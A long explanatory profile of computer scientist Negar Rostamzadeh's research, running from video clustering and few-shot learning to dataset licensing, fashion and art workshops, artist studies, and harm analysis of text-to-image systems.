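# Negar Rostamzadeh: from computer vision to responsible AI research at Google

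## Video understanding and learning from few labels: Trento, Mila and Element AI

Negar Rostamzadeh is a computer scientist in Montreal whose research began with video and now concerns the data behind generative models, which learn from examples to produce new images, text or sound. She is a Staff Research Scientist at Google Research, a Core Industry Member of Mila (the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute) and an Adjunct Professor at McGill University, according to Mila's *Portrait of Negar Rostamzadeh*. She took her doctorate at the University of Trento in Italy. During her doctorate she spent a summer at Queen Mary University of London and two years at Mila (2015 to 2017, according to Mila's *Portrait de Negar Rostamzadeh*), and interned at Google in 2016. She then became a research scientist at Element AI, a Montreal company that is now part of ServiceNow, before moving to Google.

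Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from pictures and video, such as which objects a photograph contains, where a person's hands are, or what someone in a clip is doing. Most systems learn to do this from labelled data, which consists of examples that people have marked with the right answer. For instance, someone might have to go through ten thousand photographs and mark each one "dog" or "no dog". Video takes more work to label, because the label may have to cover a stretch of time or even every frame. Much of Rostamzadeh's work before 2020 was on ways to learn from fewer labels.

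### The doctorate and its three parts

Nicu Sebe supervised her doctorate at Trento, and Ioannis Patras supervised her work at Queen Mary. At Mila, her supervisor was Aaron Courville and her co-supervisor was Chris Pal. An older Mila profile lists her subjects there as video captioning, video generation and attention, a technique that lets a neural network give more weight to some parts of its input than others. One experiment used artificial clips of handwritten digits in clutter, designed so that a single frame would rarely reveal the digit. The attention model identified and tracked the digits, though only in these synthetic clips. She co-wrote "Hierarchical Adversarially Learned Inference", a paper on generative models, with Courville and others. At Google, she joined the Machine Intelligence team under Blaise Agüera y Arcas.

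Rostamzadeh co-founded Women in Deep Learning in 2016. In 2017 she co-organised its meeting and those of Women in Machine Learning and Women in Computer Vision. She was senior program chair of the Montreal AI Symposium in 2019.

Her thesis, *Video Scene Understanding* (Rostamzadeh, 2017), is dated April 2017 and largely collects papers that she and her co-authors published at conferences from 2012 on. Its unifying subject is the descriptor, a list of numbers that summarises a piece of video so that a standard program can sort it.

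The first part adds the type of moving object to the motion descriptor. Descriptors of the time recorded where something moved and in which direction, but not what it was, so a pedestrian and a slow car could look alike. For traffic cameras, the team divided the picture into small patches and ran a pedestrian detector and a car detector over the video. For each patch they counted how often pedestrians moved in each of eight directions or stood still, did the same for cars, and grouped patches with similar counts. On 90 minutes of footage from one junction, the pedestrian counts separated the zebra crossing from the pavements, while counts of motion alone missed the crossing. The team compared the resulting maps visually, without a score. At a second, more cluttered junction, they could not get a pedestrian detector to work reliably and used positions known in advance instead, which shows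 how much the method depends on its detectors.

They applied the same idea to detecting human body parts. A detector trained on one set of videos usually does worse on another. To adapt the detector without retraining it, the team added two cues from the new footage, which were how much of a candidate region belonged to the foreground and how much of it was moving. Average accuracy over 18 body parts rose from 70.8 to 72.9 per cent, a small gain that required no new training labels.

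The second part is about time. Averaging the frames of a clip takes little compute, but it blends unlike moments, so a car that drives straight and then turns appears to do a bit of both throughout. To address this, the work used a statistical tool called the Fisher kernel. The method fits a set of bell-shaped clusters to the frames of many videos, then describes each video by how far its frames deviate from every cluster in average and spread. This keeps the variety of events but loses their order. On a set of everyday activities filmed at the University of Rochester, recognition accuracy rose from 89.11 per cent with simple accumulation to 98.75 per cent. A later variant, Hard and Soft Cluster Encoding, improved on its baselines by 6.6 per cent on the same videos and by 7.4 per cent on a collection of web video.

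### Multi-task clustering

Unlike those two parts, the third does not assume labelled clips. It uses clustering, which sorts unlabelled items into groups of similar ones. The best-known form, k-means, places a chosen number of centres and assigns every item to the nearest. The Rochester set shows five people performing each of ten activities, such as peeling a banana or dialling a phone, three times. One person's 30 clips give the algorithm very little data, but pooling everybody's clips is also difficult because two people may differ more in appearance than two activities do.

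Rostamzadeh and her co-authors treated each person as a separate task and clustered each person's clips separately, but added a penalty whenever two people's clusters disagreed. They reasoned that people have similar habits, so their clusters should resemble each other.

1. Take one frame per second, locate 18 body parts and record the direction of motion around each in eight bins. This gives 144 numbers per frame. Combine the frames into one descriptor per clip, by accumulation or with the Fisher kernel.
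2. For person t, stack the clip descriptors into a matrix Xₜ. Look for a matrix of cluster centres Cₜ and a matrix of memberships Wₜ whose product comes close to Xₜ.
3. Measure how far one person's clusters lie from another's with the earth mover's distance. Picture each cluster as a heap of earth whose size reflects the number of clips in it. The distance is the least work that turns one person's heaps into the other's, and fᵢⱼ is the amount that travels from heap i to heap j.
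4. Minimise the sum of the two:

 Σₜ ‖Xₜ − WₜCₜ‖² + λ Σₜ,ₛ Σᵢ,ⱼ fᵢⱼ ‖cᵢ(t) − cⱼ(s)‖²

Here cᵢ(t) is the i-th centre of person t, and λ sets the weight of agreement between people relative to a good fit to each person. The method solves for the flows, the memberships and the centres in turn, holding the other two fixed each time, until the result settles. Every centre must be a weighted sum of actual clips.

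A second version added a kernel, a similarity function that lets the method find groups with curved boundaries. The team also devised a separate algorithm with a convex objective, which has no false minima in which a search can get stuck. For the test they drew two of the five people at random and averaged over ten runs. The thesis tables give these clustering accuracies, in per cent:

| Method | Accumulated features | Fisher features |
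|---|---|---|
| k-means, each person apart | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| Convex matrix factorisation, each person apart | 62.7 | 63.3 |
| Earlier multi-task method, with kernel | 58.1 | 60.3 |
| New convex multi-task method | 58.5 | 60.8 |
| New earth mover's method | 66.0 | 68.3 |
| New earth mover's method, with kernel | 73.5 | 75.3 |

Sharing information between people explains only part of the last row's large lead. The earth mover's method scores three to five points higher than matrix factorisation, its closest single-person counterpart, and the kernel adds about seven more. With accumulated features, one of the two test subjects had a slightly better result when clustered alone (64.7 against 62.7). The team also reported each method at its best setting of λ, which someone with unlabelled video could not identify. To speed up the computation, they assumed that all of a person's clusters are the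 same size, which is true of the Rochester set, with its three clips per activity, but would not be true of a recording of someone's ordinary day.

In her conclusion, Rostamzadeh attributed the slow progress of video research to a lack of data. Image classification had ImageNet, a huge labelled collection, but video had no equivalent with fine-grained labels. The field has since abandoned hand-built descriptors like those of 2017 and found another way around the shortage. *Language-Guided Video Understanding with Foundation Models* (Zanella, 2026), a thesis from the same university, treats video understanding as language-guided inference and uses large pretrained models of images and text to reduce the need for supervision and training data.

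### Few-shot learning at Element AI

At Element AI, the shortage of labels became her main subject. The company's researchers worked on few-shot learning, in which a system must recognise a new category from a handful of labelled examples, sometimes only one. *Adaptive Cross-Modal Few-Shot Learning* (Xing, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2019), presented at the NeurIPS conference, proposed using words to make up for missing pictures. Chen Xing, the lead author, was then an intern at the company.

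Their method, AM3, builds on the existing method of prototypical networks. A neural network converts each image into a point in a 512-dimensional space. A category's prototype is the average of the points for its labelled images, and a new image most probably belongs to the category with the nearest prototype. To imitate the test during training, the program repeatedly draws a few categories from a large labelled collection and uses one or five images of each to classify others. The final test uses categories that don't appear in training.

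With a single labelled photograph, the prototype is that photograph, odd angle and background included. AM3 therefore brings in the category's name. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, derived from the company the word keeps in a very large body of text, and a small network translates that list into the same 512-dimensional space. The new prototype p′ of a category is a mixture of the visual prototype p and the translated word w:

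p′ = λp + (1 − λ)w, where λ = 1 / (1 + e^(−h(w)))

The function h is another small network, trained together with the rest. (This λ is unrelated to the one in the clustering formula.) The closer λ is to 1, the more weight goes to the photographs and the less to the name.

In an example with invented numbers, the space is a single line and a new picture of a husky sits at position 2. The one labelled husky photograph is at 6, and the one labelled wolf photograph is at 4. Because the wolf photograph is nearer, the image-only method gives "husky" a probability of about 12 per cent. The word "husky" is at 3 and "wolf" at 7, and h returns −1.1 for husky and 0 for wolf, so the weights λ are 0.25 and 0.5. Adding the words moves the husky prototype to 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 3 = 3.75 and the wolf prototype to 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 7 = 5.5. The new picture is now 1.75 from the husky prototype and 3.5 from the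 wolf prototype, and the probability of "husky" rises to about 85 per cent.

miniImageNet is a standard test in which the program chooses among five categories, so guessing scores 20 per cent. With one labelled image per category, AM3 raised the accuracy of a strong prototypical network from 56.52 to 65.21 per cent. With five images the gain was under one point (74.28 to 75.20), and with ten it almost disappeared (78.31 to 78.52). Xing and colleagues also found that the average λ grew with the number of images, as one would expect if the name matters most when pictures are scarce. Part of the one-image gain comes from having the name, which image-only methods lack, so methods that also used text are a fairer comparison. The best of those reached 61.59 per cent, against 65.30 for the strongest version of AM3.

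Those rivals forced images and words into one common structure. Xing and colleagues thought this too rigid for few-shot learning and kept the two sources separate. Later work still used the category's name, but replaced the adaptive mixture with better shared representations learned from far more data. *Multimodality Helps Unimodality* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2023) started from CLIP, a large model that maps pictures and text into a shared space, and counted the name as one more training example, so that one-shot learning becomes two-shot. A simple linear classifier on top was enough for the best results at the time. Xing and colleagues had averaged the word with the images in a similar way, but in the baselines that AM3 beat.

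A second project from these years reduced the effort each label required. In *Where are the Blobs*, Laradji, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2018) trained a network to count objects from a single point marked on each. Training rewarded the network for producing exactly one blob per point. On photographs of penguins, the average error fell from 5.77 to 3.74 animals per image in one of four test set-ups, but only from 3.41 to 3.28 in another.

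At Element AI she also worked on the Fashion-Gen dataset and co-founded a workshop series on computer vision for fashion, art and design.

### The Montreal Data License

Methods that need little labelled data still need some, and researchers must have the right to use it. In March 2019, AI researchers and legal professionals addressed this issue in *Towards Standardization of Data Licenses* (Benjamin, Gagnon and colleagues, 2019). Rostamzadeh was the third of six authors, who also included Chris Pal and Yoshua Bengio, the director of Mila. In her thesis, she had credited Bengio with awakening her interest in open-sourcing and sharing knowledge. This was an early paper of hers on data governance.

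The authors reviewed the terms attached to widely used research datasets and found them close to unusable for machine learning. Most licences treat "use" as a single act. Licences written for photographs or software rarely distinguish between training a model, testing one, selling its predictions and selling the model itself. It is unclear whether a ban on "commercial use" covers a company scientist doing basic research, or a university whose technology office later patents the result. "Research only" is just as unclear, because research is often the first step towards a product. Share-alike clauses require users to pass on "derivative works" under the same terms, but it was unsettled whether a trained model is a derivative work of its training data.

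Benjamin and colleagues thought that this vagueness rewards careless firms, because careful ones avoid doubtful datasets and work with less data. They expected small and medium-sized companies to suffer most, because universities can often rely on copyright exceptions and large corporations can afford to go to court.

Their answer was a menu of separate rights, from which the owner of a dataset picks. Four concern the data itself: to view and evaluate it, to add labels, to distribute it, and to transform it into a new representation that can stand in for the original. Six more concern models. The authors illustrated them with a database of past stock trades:

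| Right | What the holder may do with the stock data |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Train and compare models to see how well they perform, then discard what they learned |
| Research | Keep the trained models and experiment with them, without trading or giving advice |
| Publish | Also release those models, for others to use in research or publication only |
| Internal use | Trade the firm's own money on the predictions |
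| Output commercialisation | Sell predictions or trade clients' money, but keep the model in house |
| Model commercialisation | Sell the model itself |

An owner can add conditions, such as credit for the source or a ban on military use. A website generated the licence text and a one-page summary chart from the chosen options.

The scheme's authors acknowledged that clear terms cannot fix data that someone collected unlawfully. They cited IBM's collection of face photographs from Flickr, which was assembled to reduce bias in face analysis but may have breached privacy rights. A licence governs what the recipient may do with the data, so it does not help people who never agreed to be included.

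The paper's aim was a standard comparable to the handful of licences that dominate open-source software. The licence has not become one, though people still refer to it. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) cites it as a proposal for normalising dataset terms. Digital Supercluster's *Data Use and Sharing* (2023), a Canadian guide for companies, refers readers to it for examples of how to describe a permitted purpose, but Benjamin and Gagnon contributed to that guide, so this is weak evidence of independent uptake. ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalogue, keeps the text in its entry *Montreal Data License (MDL)*. Chandrasekhar, in *New licensing initiatives for AI training data*, presents it as one of several competing schemes, beside the Responsible AI Licenses and a licence for African-language datasets, and slides by Chandrasekhar (2026) still list it.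 These sources discuss or copy the licence, but none shows that many dataset owners adopted it. The problem remains unsolved. Research published in March 2025 by MLCommons, the ODI and Duke, described on the catalogue page *AI-Ready Licenses*, again proposes modular, standardised terms for AI data, which have not yet been widely adopted.

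## Workshops on fashion and art, and the move to Google's Ethical AI team

While studying few-shot learning at Element AI, Rostamzadeh also worked with pictures of clothes. In 2018 she and six colleagues released a dataset for text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. They wanted a designer to be able to describe a garment and see it. In *Fashion-Gen*, Rostamzadeh, Hosseini and colleagues (2018) pointed out that researchers had been using datasets made for other purposes, such as telling bird species apart, and that the captions were often too general to capture fine detail.

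### Fashion-Gen

The photographs came from the fashion retailer SSENSE. Each is 1360 by 1360 pixels and has a paragraph-long description written by a professional. The studio lighting is consistent, and most items are shown from several angles. The dataset is usually said to contain 293,008 images, with 260,480 for training and 32,528 for validation. The team also withheld a test set of 32,528, which brings the total to 325,536 images of 78,850 items in 48 categories.

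To give others something to beat, the team trained two versions of a system called StackGAN. A GAN, or generative adversarial network, consists of a generator that makes pictures and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. The team rated the results with the Inception Score:

IS = exp( average over images x of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) )

Here p(y|x) is the probability that a separate classifier assigns to category y for image x, p(y) is the average of those probabilities over all images, and KL measures how much p(y|x) differs from p(y). The score is 10 if the classifier assigns each image to one category with probability 1 and the images are spread evenly over ten categories, and it is 1 if every image is a shoe.

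Real photographs scored 9.71, the first StackGAN 6.50 and the second 5.54. Yet Rostamzadeh and her co-authors thought the second StackGAN's images looked better. It scored lower because its images varied too little, a failure called mode collapse. The score also ignores the text, so a convincing image of trousers scores just as well if the description asked for a blazer. For these reasons the team planned to let people choose the winner of its public challenge. Ten evaluators would each read a description, look at five images from every entry and rank the best three sets.

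### The CVFAD workshops

The challenge was part of the first workshop on Computer Vision for Fashion, Art and Design (CVFAD), which Rostamzadeh co-founded. The workshop took place in 2018 at ECCV, a European computer vision conference. In *Ethics and Creativity in Computer Vision*, a look back at the series, Rostamzadeh, Denton and Petrini (2021) recall that the first edition also had an art gallery, which Luba Elliott and Xavier Snelgrove organised for the growing number of artists working with these tools.

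The twelve topics suggested in the first call for papers, *Paper Track* (2018), include virtual fitting rooms, product search, automatic tagging and trend forecasting, and none concerns bias or culture. The titles of the 13 accepted papers are also technical. The best-paper award went to a paper on a method for generating design ideas.

The second edition took place in Seoul in November 2019, at the ICCV conference. Lefakis's (2019) call for submissions, *ICCV Workshop on Computer Vision for Fashion, Art, and Design*, listed seven keynote talks, another art gallery and two challenges, Fashion-Gen and DeepFashion2. The organisers' retrospective instead lists DeepFashion2 and Fashion IQ, a contest in finding clothes from verbal feedback, for the 2019 and 2020 editions. The topics were still mostly commercial, though they now included predicting body shape. Adriana Kovashka, a computer scientist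 at the University of Pittsburgh, spoke about bias in advertising and political campaigns, and a panel discussed the harm that can follow when the fashion industry and its datasets leave people out.

By the third edition, at CVPR in June 2020, the workshop's papers had begun to address such concerns. The programme lists one on dressing diverse body shapes, though most of the other twelve are about retrieval, fitting and similar technical problems (CVPR, 2020). There was no art gallery that year. CVFAD continued after 2020. CVF's *Computer Vision for Fashion, Art, and Design* (2021) contains papers from the next edition, and CVPR's *Workshop on Computer Vision for Fashion, Art, and Design* (2024) lists Ziad Al-Halah as its organiser.

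### The Ethical AI team

Before the 2020 workshop, the conference newspaper, CVPR Daily, interviewed Rostamzadeh and her co-organiser Hui Wu of IBM Research. The article, *3rd Workshop on Computer Vision for Fashion, Art and Design*, describes Rostamzadeh as a research scientist in the Ethical AI team at Google Brain, then the company's deep-learning research group. She was working on robustness testing, which checks whether a system still performs well when its inputs change. An older Mila profile gives her subject there as the social impact of computer vision.

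In the interview, she said that some of the vision applications her field was creating could be harmful because they failed to address specific communities. She connected this concern with her work in the Ethical AI team, and CVPR Daily quotes her as wanting datasets with more body shapes and with clothes from more cultures, beyond "a few particular designers". She also wanted to re-examine her own work, saying, "I'm really keen to look back over everything I've done". Fashion-Gen was an obvious candidate because its data came from a single retailer.

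Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru led the team, which studied the social effects of AI and ways to document and test it. Before joining, Rostamzadeh and the rest of the Fashion-Gen team had thanked Gebru for comments that greatly improved their paper. In December 2020 Gebru left Google after a dispute with managers over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. In February 2021 Google placed its work on responsible AI under Marian Croak, an engineering executive, and dismissed Mitchell, saying she had broken its conduct and security rules. Mitchell had criticised the company's treatment of Gebru. Rostamzadeh stayed at Google and is now on its Responsible AI team, according to her Google Research staff page.

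### When borrowing becomes appropriation

In June 2021 Rostamzadeh and others started a new workshop series at CVPR, Ethical Considerations in Creative Applications of Computer Vision (EC3V). Ethics was now the main subject, and the organisers asked for papers on cultural appropriation, gender stereotypes and the dominance of western designs. The workshop again included an art gallery, with work by more than 60 artists. Jake Elwes showed a double act by a drag queen and the performer's deepfake clone. Nouf Aljowaysir used generative techniques to expose a western colonial gaze in AI systems.

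Much of the discussion concerned two questions, the first of which was when borrowing a style becomes cultural appropriation. Rostamzadeh and colleagues accepted that generative tools can introduce people to art they would otherwise never encounter. But the same tools make it easier to take from a marginalised culture without understanding what a pattern means, investing in the people who made it or giving them a say. If a western fashion house reuses a traditional African pattern, should it share the profit? Copyright offers little help, because it depends on an identifiable author and such patterns developed over generations within a group.

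Rostamzadeh had already met this problem in a project with Lindiwe Malobola of the University of the Witwatersrand and Shakir Mohamed of DeepMind. In *se-Shweshwe Inspired Fashion Generation* (Malobola et al., 2022), they note that existing fashion datasets, including Fashion-Gen, consist mainly of western clothing and do not record where the items come from. They built what they believed was the first dataset of African fashion, around se-Shweshwe, a printed cotton that many people in Southern Africa wear at weddings and other ceremonies. In South Africa, 70 per cent of cultural fashion businesses are informal, and sewing samples is expensive. They hoped that a designer could turn a sketch into a realistic picture and win an order before cutting any cloth.

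They found 640 photographs through an image search, removed faces and backgrounds, and kept 500. Software turned each photograph into a pencil sketch, giving them 400 pairs for training and 100 for testing. They then adapted Pix2pix, a GAN that translates one kind of image into another. With so few examples, training was delicate. Neither spectral normalisation, a technique for stabilising the generator, nor training the discriminator more often helped by itself, but the two worked well together. The team judged the pictures by an automatic quality score and did not report a trial with designers.

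The cloth's history makes it hard to say who should be paid. The cloth goes back to Indian cotton that became popular in Europe, and traders brought it from there to South Africa. Batswana, Xhosa and Basotho people have made it part of their traditional dress, while a company in the Eastern Cape manufactures the trademarked fabric and owns the rights to its most popular brand. Malobola and colleagues thought that a designer who borrows should have respectful intent and consider commercialisation, power and the survival of the culture. These are sensible considerations, but they would not settle a dispute. The project also had its own consent problem, because its photographs came from social media, blogs and forums, and Malobola and colleagues do not report asking the photographers or dressmakers for permission.

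### Inspiration or memorisation

The other question from the 2021 workshop was whether a model takes inspiration from its training pictures or memorises them. Like a person who has studied a thousand paintings, a model may produce something new or copy one of them. Even when the result is new, the artist who used the model, the inventor of the algorithm and everyone whose pictures were used in training have a claim to credit. Rostamzadeh and colleagues asked how to divide the credit but did not propose a rule. They also offered no way to detect memorisation, a problem that Rostamzadeh later took up in technical work.

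At the workshop, Vinay Prabhu and a co-author credited as Isiain gave a talk on their paper "A taxonomy of concerns concerning neural art", in which they criticised how the organisers had run the gallery and its submission process. The retrospective lists the talk among the event's fruitful conversations but does not include the objections or a reply to them.

Prabhu's earlier work suggests one likely source of unease about such art. In *Large image datasets* (2020), Prabhu and Abeba Birhane compared neural art with ivory carving, where a beautiful object may depend on a hidden wrong. The wrong they had in mind was the use of people's photographs without their consent. They used an online tool to blend an image from the categories "bikini", "brassiere" and "comic book", then asked volunteers to comment on it as art. None suspected its origins.

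A year after the talk, Rostamzadeh co-wrote a paper criticizing conference galleries. In *Looking at Creative ML Blindspots with a Sociological Lens*, Burgdorf, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) argued that the artists who show work there typically have computing power and contacts at well-known universities or technology companies. Those contacts also help them describe their art in the technical language that the field rewards. The team drew on sociological research into other creative fields, such as a study of Broadway musicals which found that the most creative work came from collaboration networks that were neither too closed nor too scattered.

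EC3V returned each year until at least 2024. The 2023 edition focused on how image generators perform outside western settings. According to CVPR's *Third Workshop on Ethical Considerations in Creative Applications of Computer Vision*, the Ugandan filmmaker Dilman Dila and the technologist Tong Wu showed how they were using such tools to create characters for Dila's next film. In *Fourth Workshop on Ethical Considerations in Creative applications of Computer Vision* (2024), the organisers invited retrospective papers on art galleries at academic conferences. They also acknowledged that the conceptual artists who exhibit there do not represent artists in general, most of whom work in commercial or small markets. CVPR now has its own gallery, which Elliott curates. She selected 114 works from 265 submissions for 2026, according to the CVPR Art Gallery (2026).

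### Artsheets

Many of the concerns raised at the workshop stem from training data, so one practical response is to document that data. A datasheet is a questionnaire that records how a dataset was made, what it contains and how people should use it. Gebru and others had proposed a general version, which *Artsheets for Art Datasets* (Srinivasan, Denton and colleagues, 2021) adapted for art and music. Rostamzadeh was the fourth of the paper's six authors. Of its 44 questions, 27 are new.

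The additions reflect how art reaches a dataset. Before a painting becomes training data, someone has to buy, keep and photograph it, and each step leaves other works out. In one study the team cited, 85 per cent of the artists in 18 major American museums were white and 87 per cent were men. A dataset built from those museums' collections would have the same imbalance even if its makers sampled perfectly. The new questions therefore cover why the original collection included the works it did, who has owned them, and whether Indigenous groups approved the use of their works. A separate group covers material generated by a model, including what the model was trained on and how much computing it took.

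The team tried the questionnaire on two existing datasets. ArtEmis contains people's emotional reactions to paintings, and JS Fake Chorales contains computer-made music in the style of Bach. Both were largely western, with little information about where the works came from. ArtEmis depends on subjective judgements, yet its documentation does not identify the people who made them. The trial showed that the questions can expose gaps, but the team filled in the forms itself, from public documents, so it did not test whether busy dataset makers would do the same. Srinivasan and colleagues consulted art historians and generative artists but could not work directly with traditional artists, and they left fashion for a future version.

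### Asking the artists

At the NeurIPS conference in 2022, Rostamzadeh gave a tutorial called *Creative Culture and Machine Learning* with Cheng-Zhi Anna Huang, who works on music generation, and Mark Riedl, who works on computer storytelling. Its abstract distinguishes between harm caused by the tools themselves, such as biased output and deepfakes, and inequity in the work people make with them. The presenters also discussed how the technology might change cultural diversity in the long run.

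Around the same time, Shelby, Rismani and Rostamzadeh (2024) recruited 15 artists from 10 countries, including India, Kenya, Poland and Zimbabwe, for *Generative AI in Creative Practice*. Recruitment began in October 2022, weeks after OpenAI opened its image generator DALL-E 2 to everyone. The artists met online for two days, with introductory talks on the first day and three workshops on the second. The workshops covered their creative process, possible harms and how to reduce those harms. Two of the researchers independently coded the transcripts, notes and whiteboards, then grouped their findings into "folk theories", the beliefs that people form about a technology from everyday experience.

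The researchers found the 15 artists through Google Arts & Culture and the artists' own contacts, and all 15 already used text-to-image models in their work. The researchers acknowledged that such a group probably likes the technology more than most artists do. It cannot represent illustrators who refuse to use the models or fear losing work to them. Another study listed on Rostamzadeh's Google Research page covers a wider range of attitudes through interviews with 10 disabled creative workers, some of whom deliberately avoid generative AI.

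The artists said they sometimes used the model for convenience. A Polish documentary filmmaker made mood boards with it, and an Indian artist used it to explain abstract ideas to a collaborator. At other times they treated it as a medium, like clay or photography, and its blurs and distortions were part of the appeal. They welcomed the access it gave to people without formal training, but they thought creativity required pushing the model beyond its ordinary uses, not just typing a prompt.

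That attitude shaped the artists' answers about harm. Shelby and colleagues had introduced the subject with a talk on sociotechnical harms, which arise from a technology together with the people, institutions and culture around it. Many of the artists worried about harm to the model. They said that engineers who remove glitches also remove what makes it interesting, and the Indian artist feared that the models would become "stencils as opposed to pencils". The artists also said that safety filters can block art that shows something ugly in order to criticise it.

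They saw harm to people too, though they thought it depended on the setting. Film crews might lose work, for instance, and a stereotype that serves as criticism in a gallery could do harm in a newspaper. All of them wanted meaningful consent before an artist's images were used as training data. A French participant said that imitation dilutes an artist's style, and that someone had trained a model on photographs of a fellow artist and produced realistic pictures of him doing things he had never done.

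These views conflict, because a filter that stops a model from imitating a living person also limits what artists can make with it. In the discussion of protection, a British artist wanted the option to switch off every guardrail, while the French participant wanted finer control but was happy to keep some limits. The group agreed that makers should be open about what a model can do and what they left out. They also thought that artists, developers and moderators should share responsibility, and that artists who gain more control should accept more responsibility. A Kenyan participant had looked through LAION-5B, a huge public collection of captioned images, and found Maasai people wrongly labelled. Artists could not correct this by changing a model's settings, so he wanted a model trained on accurate labels that reflected his own culture.

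## Research at Google on harms and evaluation

In 2020 Rostamzadeh was working on robustness testing at Google, and in 2021 she was the first author of a short paper on what the usual tests miss. Researchers normally test a model on examples they held back from the training data and count the right answers. Because those examples come from the same source as the training data, the score measures how well the model has learned that source, but it is a poor predictor of how the model will behave when people use it elsewhere.

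Other researchers had responded by testing models on data from new places or under changed conditions. In *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) argued that such tests do not go far enough, because the result is still an average over a dataset, which gives every example and every mistake the same weight. Their example is a self-driving car, for which misclassifying a can on the street is far less serious than misclassifying a pedestrian. Suppose the car's vision system classifies 10,000 objects and gets 100 wrong. It scores 99 per cent whether all 100 mistakes involve litter or ten of them involve people. The score also does not reflect the surroundings, although a missed stop sign matters more when a cyclist is crossing.

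Software engineers write test cases for particular conditions, including rare ones, and decide beforehand what counts as a pass. In AI, Guida and Mauri proposed something similar in 1986, testing language programs on a random sample and also on many rewordings of the same sentence, but purely statistical tests took over after the successes of the 1990s. Rostamzadeh and colleagues recommended writing test cases for rare situations, ranking failures by severity, checking whether some groups experience more failures, and testing the model together with the components around it. They did not run an experiment to show that this catches more failures, and they did not settle who should decide how severe a failure is.

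### Five types of harm

Testers can only write test cases for failures that someone has thought of. To help them think of more, *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviews how computing researchers describe harm and organises the descriptions into a taxonomy. Renee Shelby, who was at Google Research and the Australian National University, wrote it with Shalaleh Rismani and AJung Moon of McGill University, among others. All three became regular collaborators of Rostamzadeh's.

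The team found 85 articles through a database search. They added 125 by following up citations and searching the websites of relevant organisations, then discarded 38, leaving 172 works. Two researchers recorded every harm these works described, and the team then grouped similar ones into five types. Three of the types had established names in research on fairness. The other two, interpersonal and social system harm, bring together work on subjects as different as privacy, stalking, disinformation and pollution. The table applies all five to a text-to-image tool.

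| Type of harm | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | The system reinforces beliefs that place some social groups below others, or it leaves groups out | Asked for a doctor, the tool almost always draws a man |
| Allocative | The system withholds information, opportunities or resources, especially from groups that already have less | Clients use imitations of an artist's style and stop paying the artist |
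| Quality-of-service | The system works worse for some groups than for others | The tool draws western weddings well and Xhosa weddings badly, so a Xhosa artist has to keep rewording the request |
| Interpersonal | The system damages relations between people, or someone's privacy, safety, control or well-being | A man makes sexual pictures of a former partner without her consent |
| Social system | The system has large-scale effects on knowledge, culture, politics, the economy or the environment | Fake news photographs spread until people distrust real ones |

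The taxonomy's categories overlap. The fake sexual pictures harm one woman but may also demean women as a group, and the taxonomy lists alienation under both representational and quality-of-service harm. Any total of a system's harms would therefore depend on how they were sorted, and Shelby and colleagues advised against using the taxonomy to quantify how harmful a system is overall. They also acknowledged that their sources were mostly academic, in English and western in outlook, and left out the work of community campaigners. The taxonomy might also discourage practitioners from imagining harms that it does not list.

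### Two methods from safety engineering

Engineers who work on aircraft and nuclear plants have methods for finding where in a system harms begin, which a list of harms does not show. The same group of researchers examined whether two of these methods would work for machine learning.

Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) breaks a product or process into parts:

1. List what each part or step has to do.
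2. Identify the ways in which it could fail.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Find the cause and score how likely it is, again from 1 to 10.
5. Work out how anyone would notice, and give the highest scores to failures that are hardest to detect.
6. Multiply the three scores and deal with the highest results first.

Suppose a filter removes one community's slang from the training data. An analyst might score this 6 for severity, 7 for likelihood and 9 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to 378. If the tool stopped producing pictures, everyone would notice at once, so that failure might score 9, 2 and 1, which multiply to 18. These scores are invented, but they show how the method can draw attention to problems that a team would otherwise overlook.

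System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) focuses on the connections between the parts of a system. Analysts first decide which losses to prevent, such as a loss of diversity or of reputation. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part and what feedback the controller receives. For every control action, they ask what would happen if it were missing, wrong or badly timed, and how that could happen. STPA can therefore find dangers even when every part works as designed.

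In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied both methods to text-to-image tools at three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with filters that check requests and pictures, and a filmmaker using the finished tool. They drew on workshops with artists, interviews with eight people who had worked on such tools, and public documents. They identified more than 50 possible failures and hazards, although they knew little about the model's inner workings and did not analyse them.

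Some were familiar, such as filters that let pornography through. The team had not seen another discussed before. Google's published description of the training data for its Parti model includes a filter that removes non-English text, and such a filter might also remove new English words or words that only certain social groups use. New words often come from marginalised communities, so artists from those communities might find that the tool cannot draw what they ask for. An ordinary test might miss this, because test data passed through the same filter would also lack those words.

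STPA also uncovered problems in how people work together. The ethics staff might send their filtering requirements too late for the product team to use. In another scenario, the product team never sees the results of the filter that checks finished pictures, so it cannot correct the model.

All of these are possibilities the researchers worked out on paper. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and they checked their results against literature they already knew well. Nobody did the same exercise without FMEA and STPA, so it is hard to tell how much of the results came from these methods and how much from the researchers' own expertise.

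### Why practitioners had doubts

Before the case study, Rismani interviewed 30 industry practitioners for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022). The practitioners came from six companies, and their jobs involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. She introduced FMEA with the example of a car tyre and STPA with that of a new surgical technique, then discussed each method with them for about ten minutes.

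The practitioners liked the structure, because their existing methods were often improvised. They did not share a definition of risk. One product manager said that sociologists think in terms of harm and engineers in terms of failure. But many practitioners doubted that their companies would adopt either method. Companies reward product teams for launching products and research teams for publishing papers, and a careful risk analysis delays both. Ethics reviews were sometimes voluntary, and the people who found a problem often had no power to fix it. Another product manager thought that companies would have to "hire an entirely new type of person". STPA seemed especially demanding because it requires cooperation between many teams, and practitioners wanted evidence that it works before investing in it.

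Other doubts were about the technology. A large model has no separate parts with clear functions to list, and a general-purpose model has no single use to analyse. FMEA also requires a likelihood score, but one researcher said it is often impossible to tell whether a risk is 10 or 90 per cent likely.

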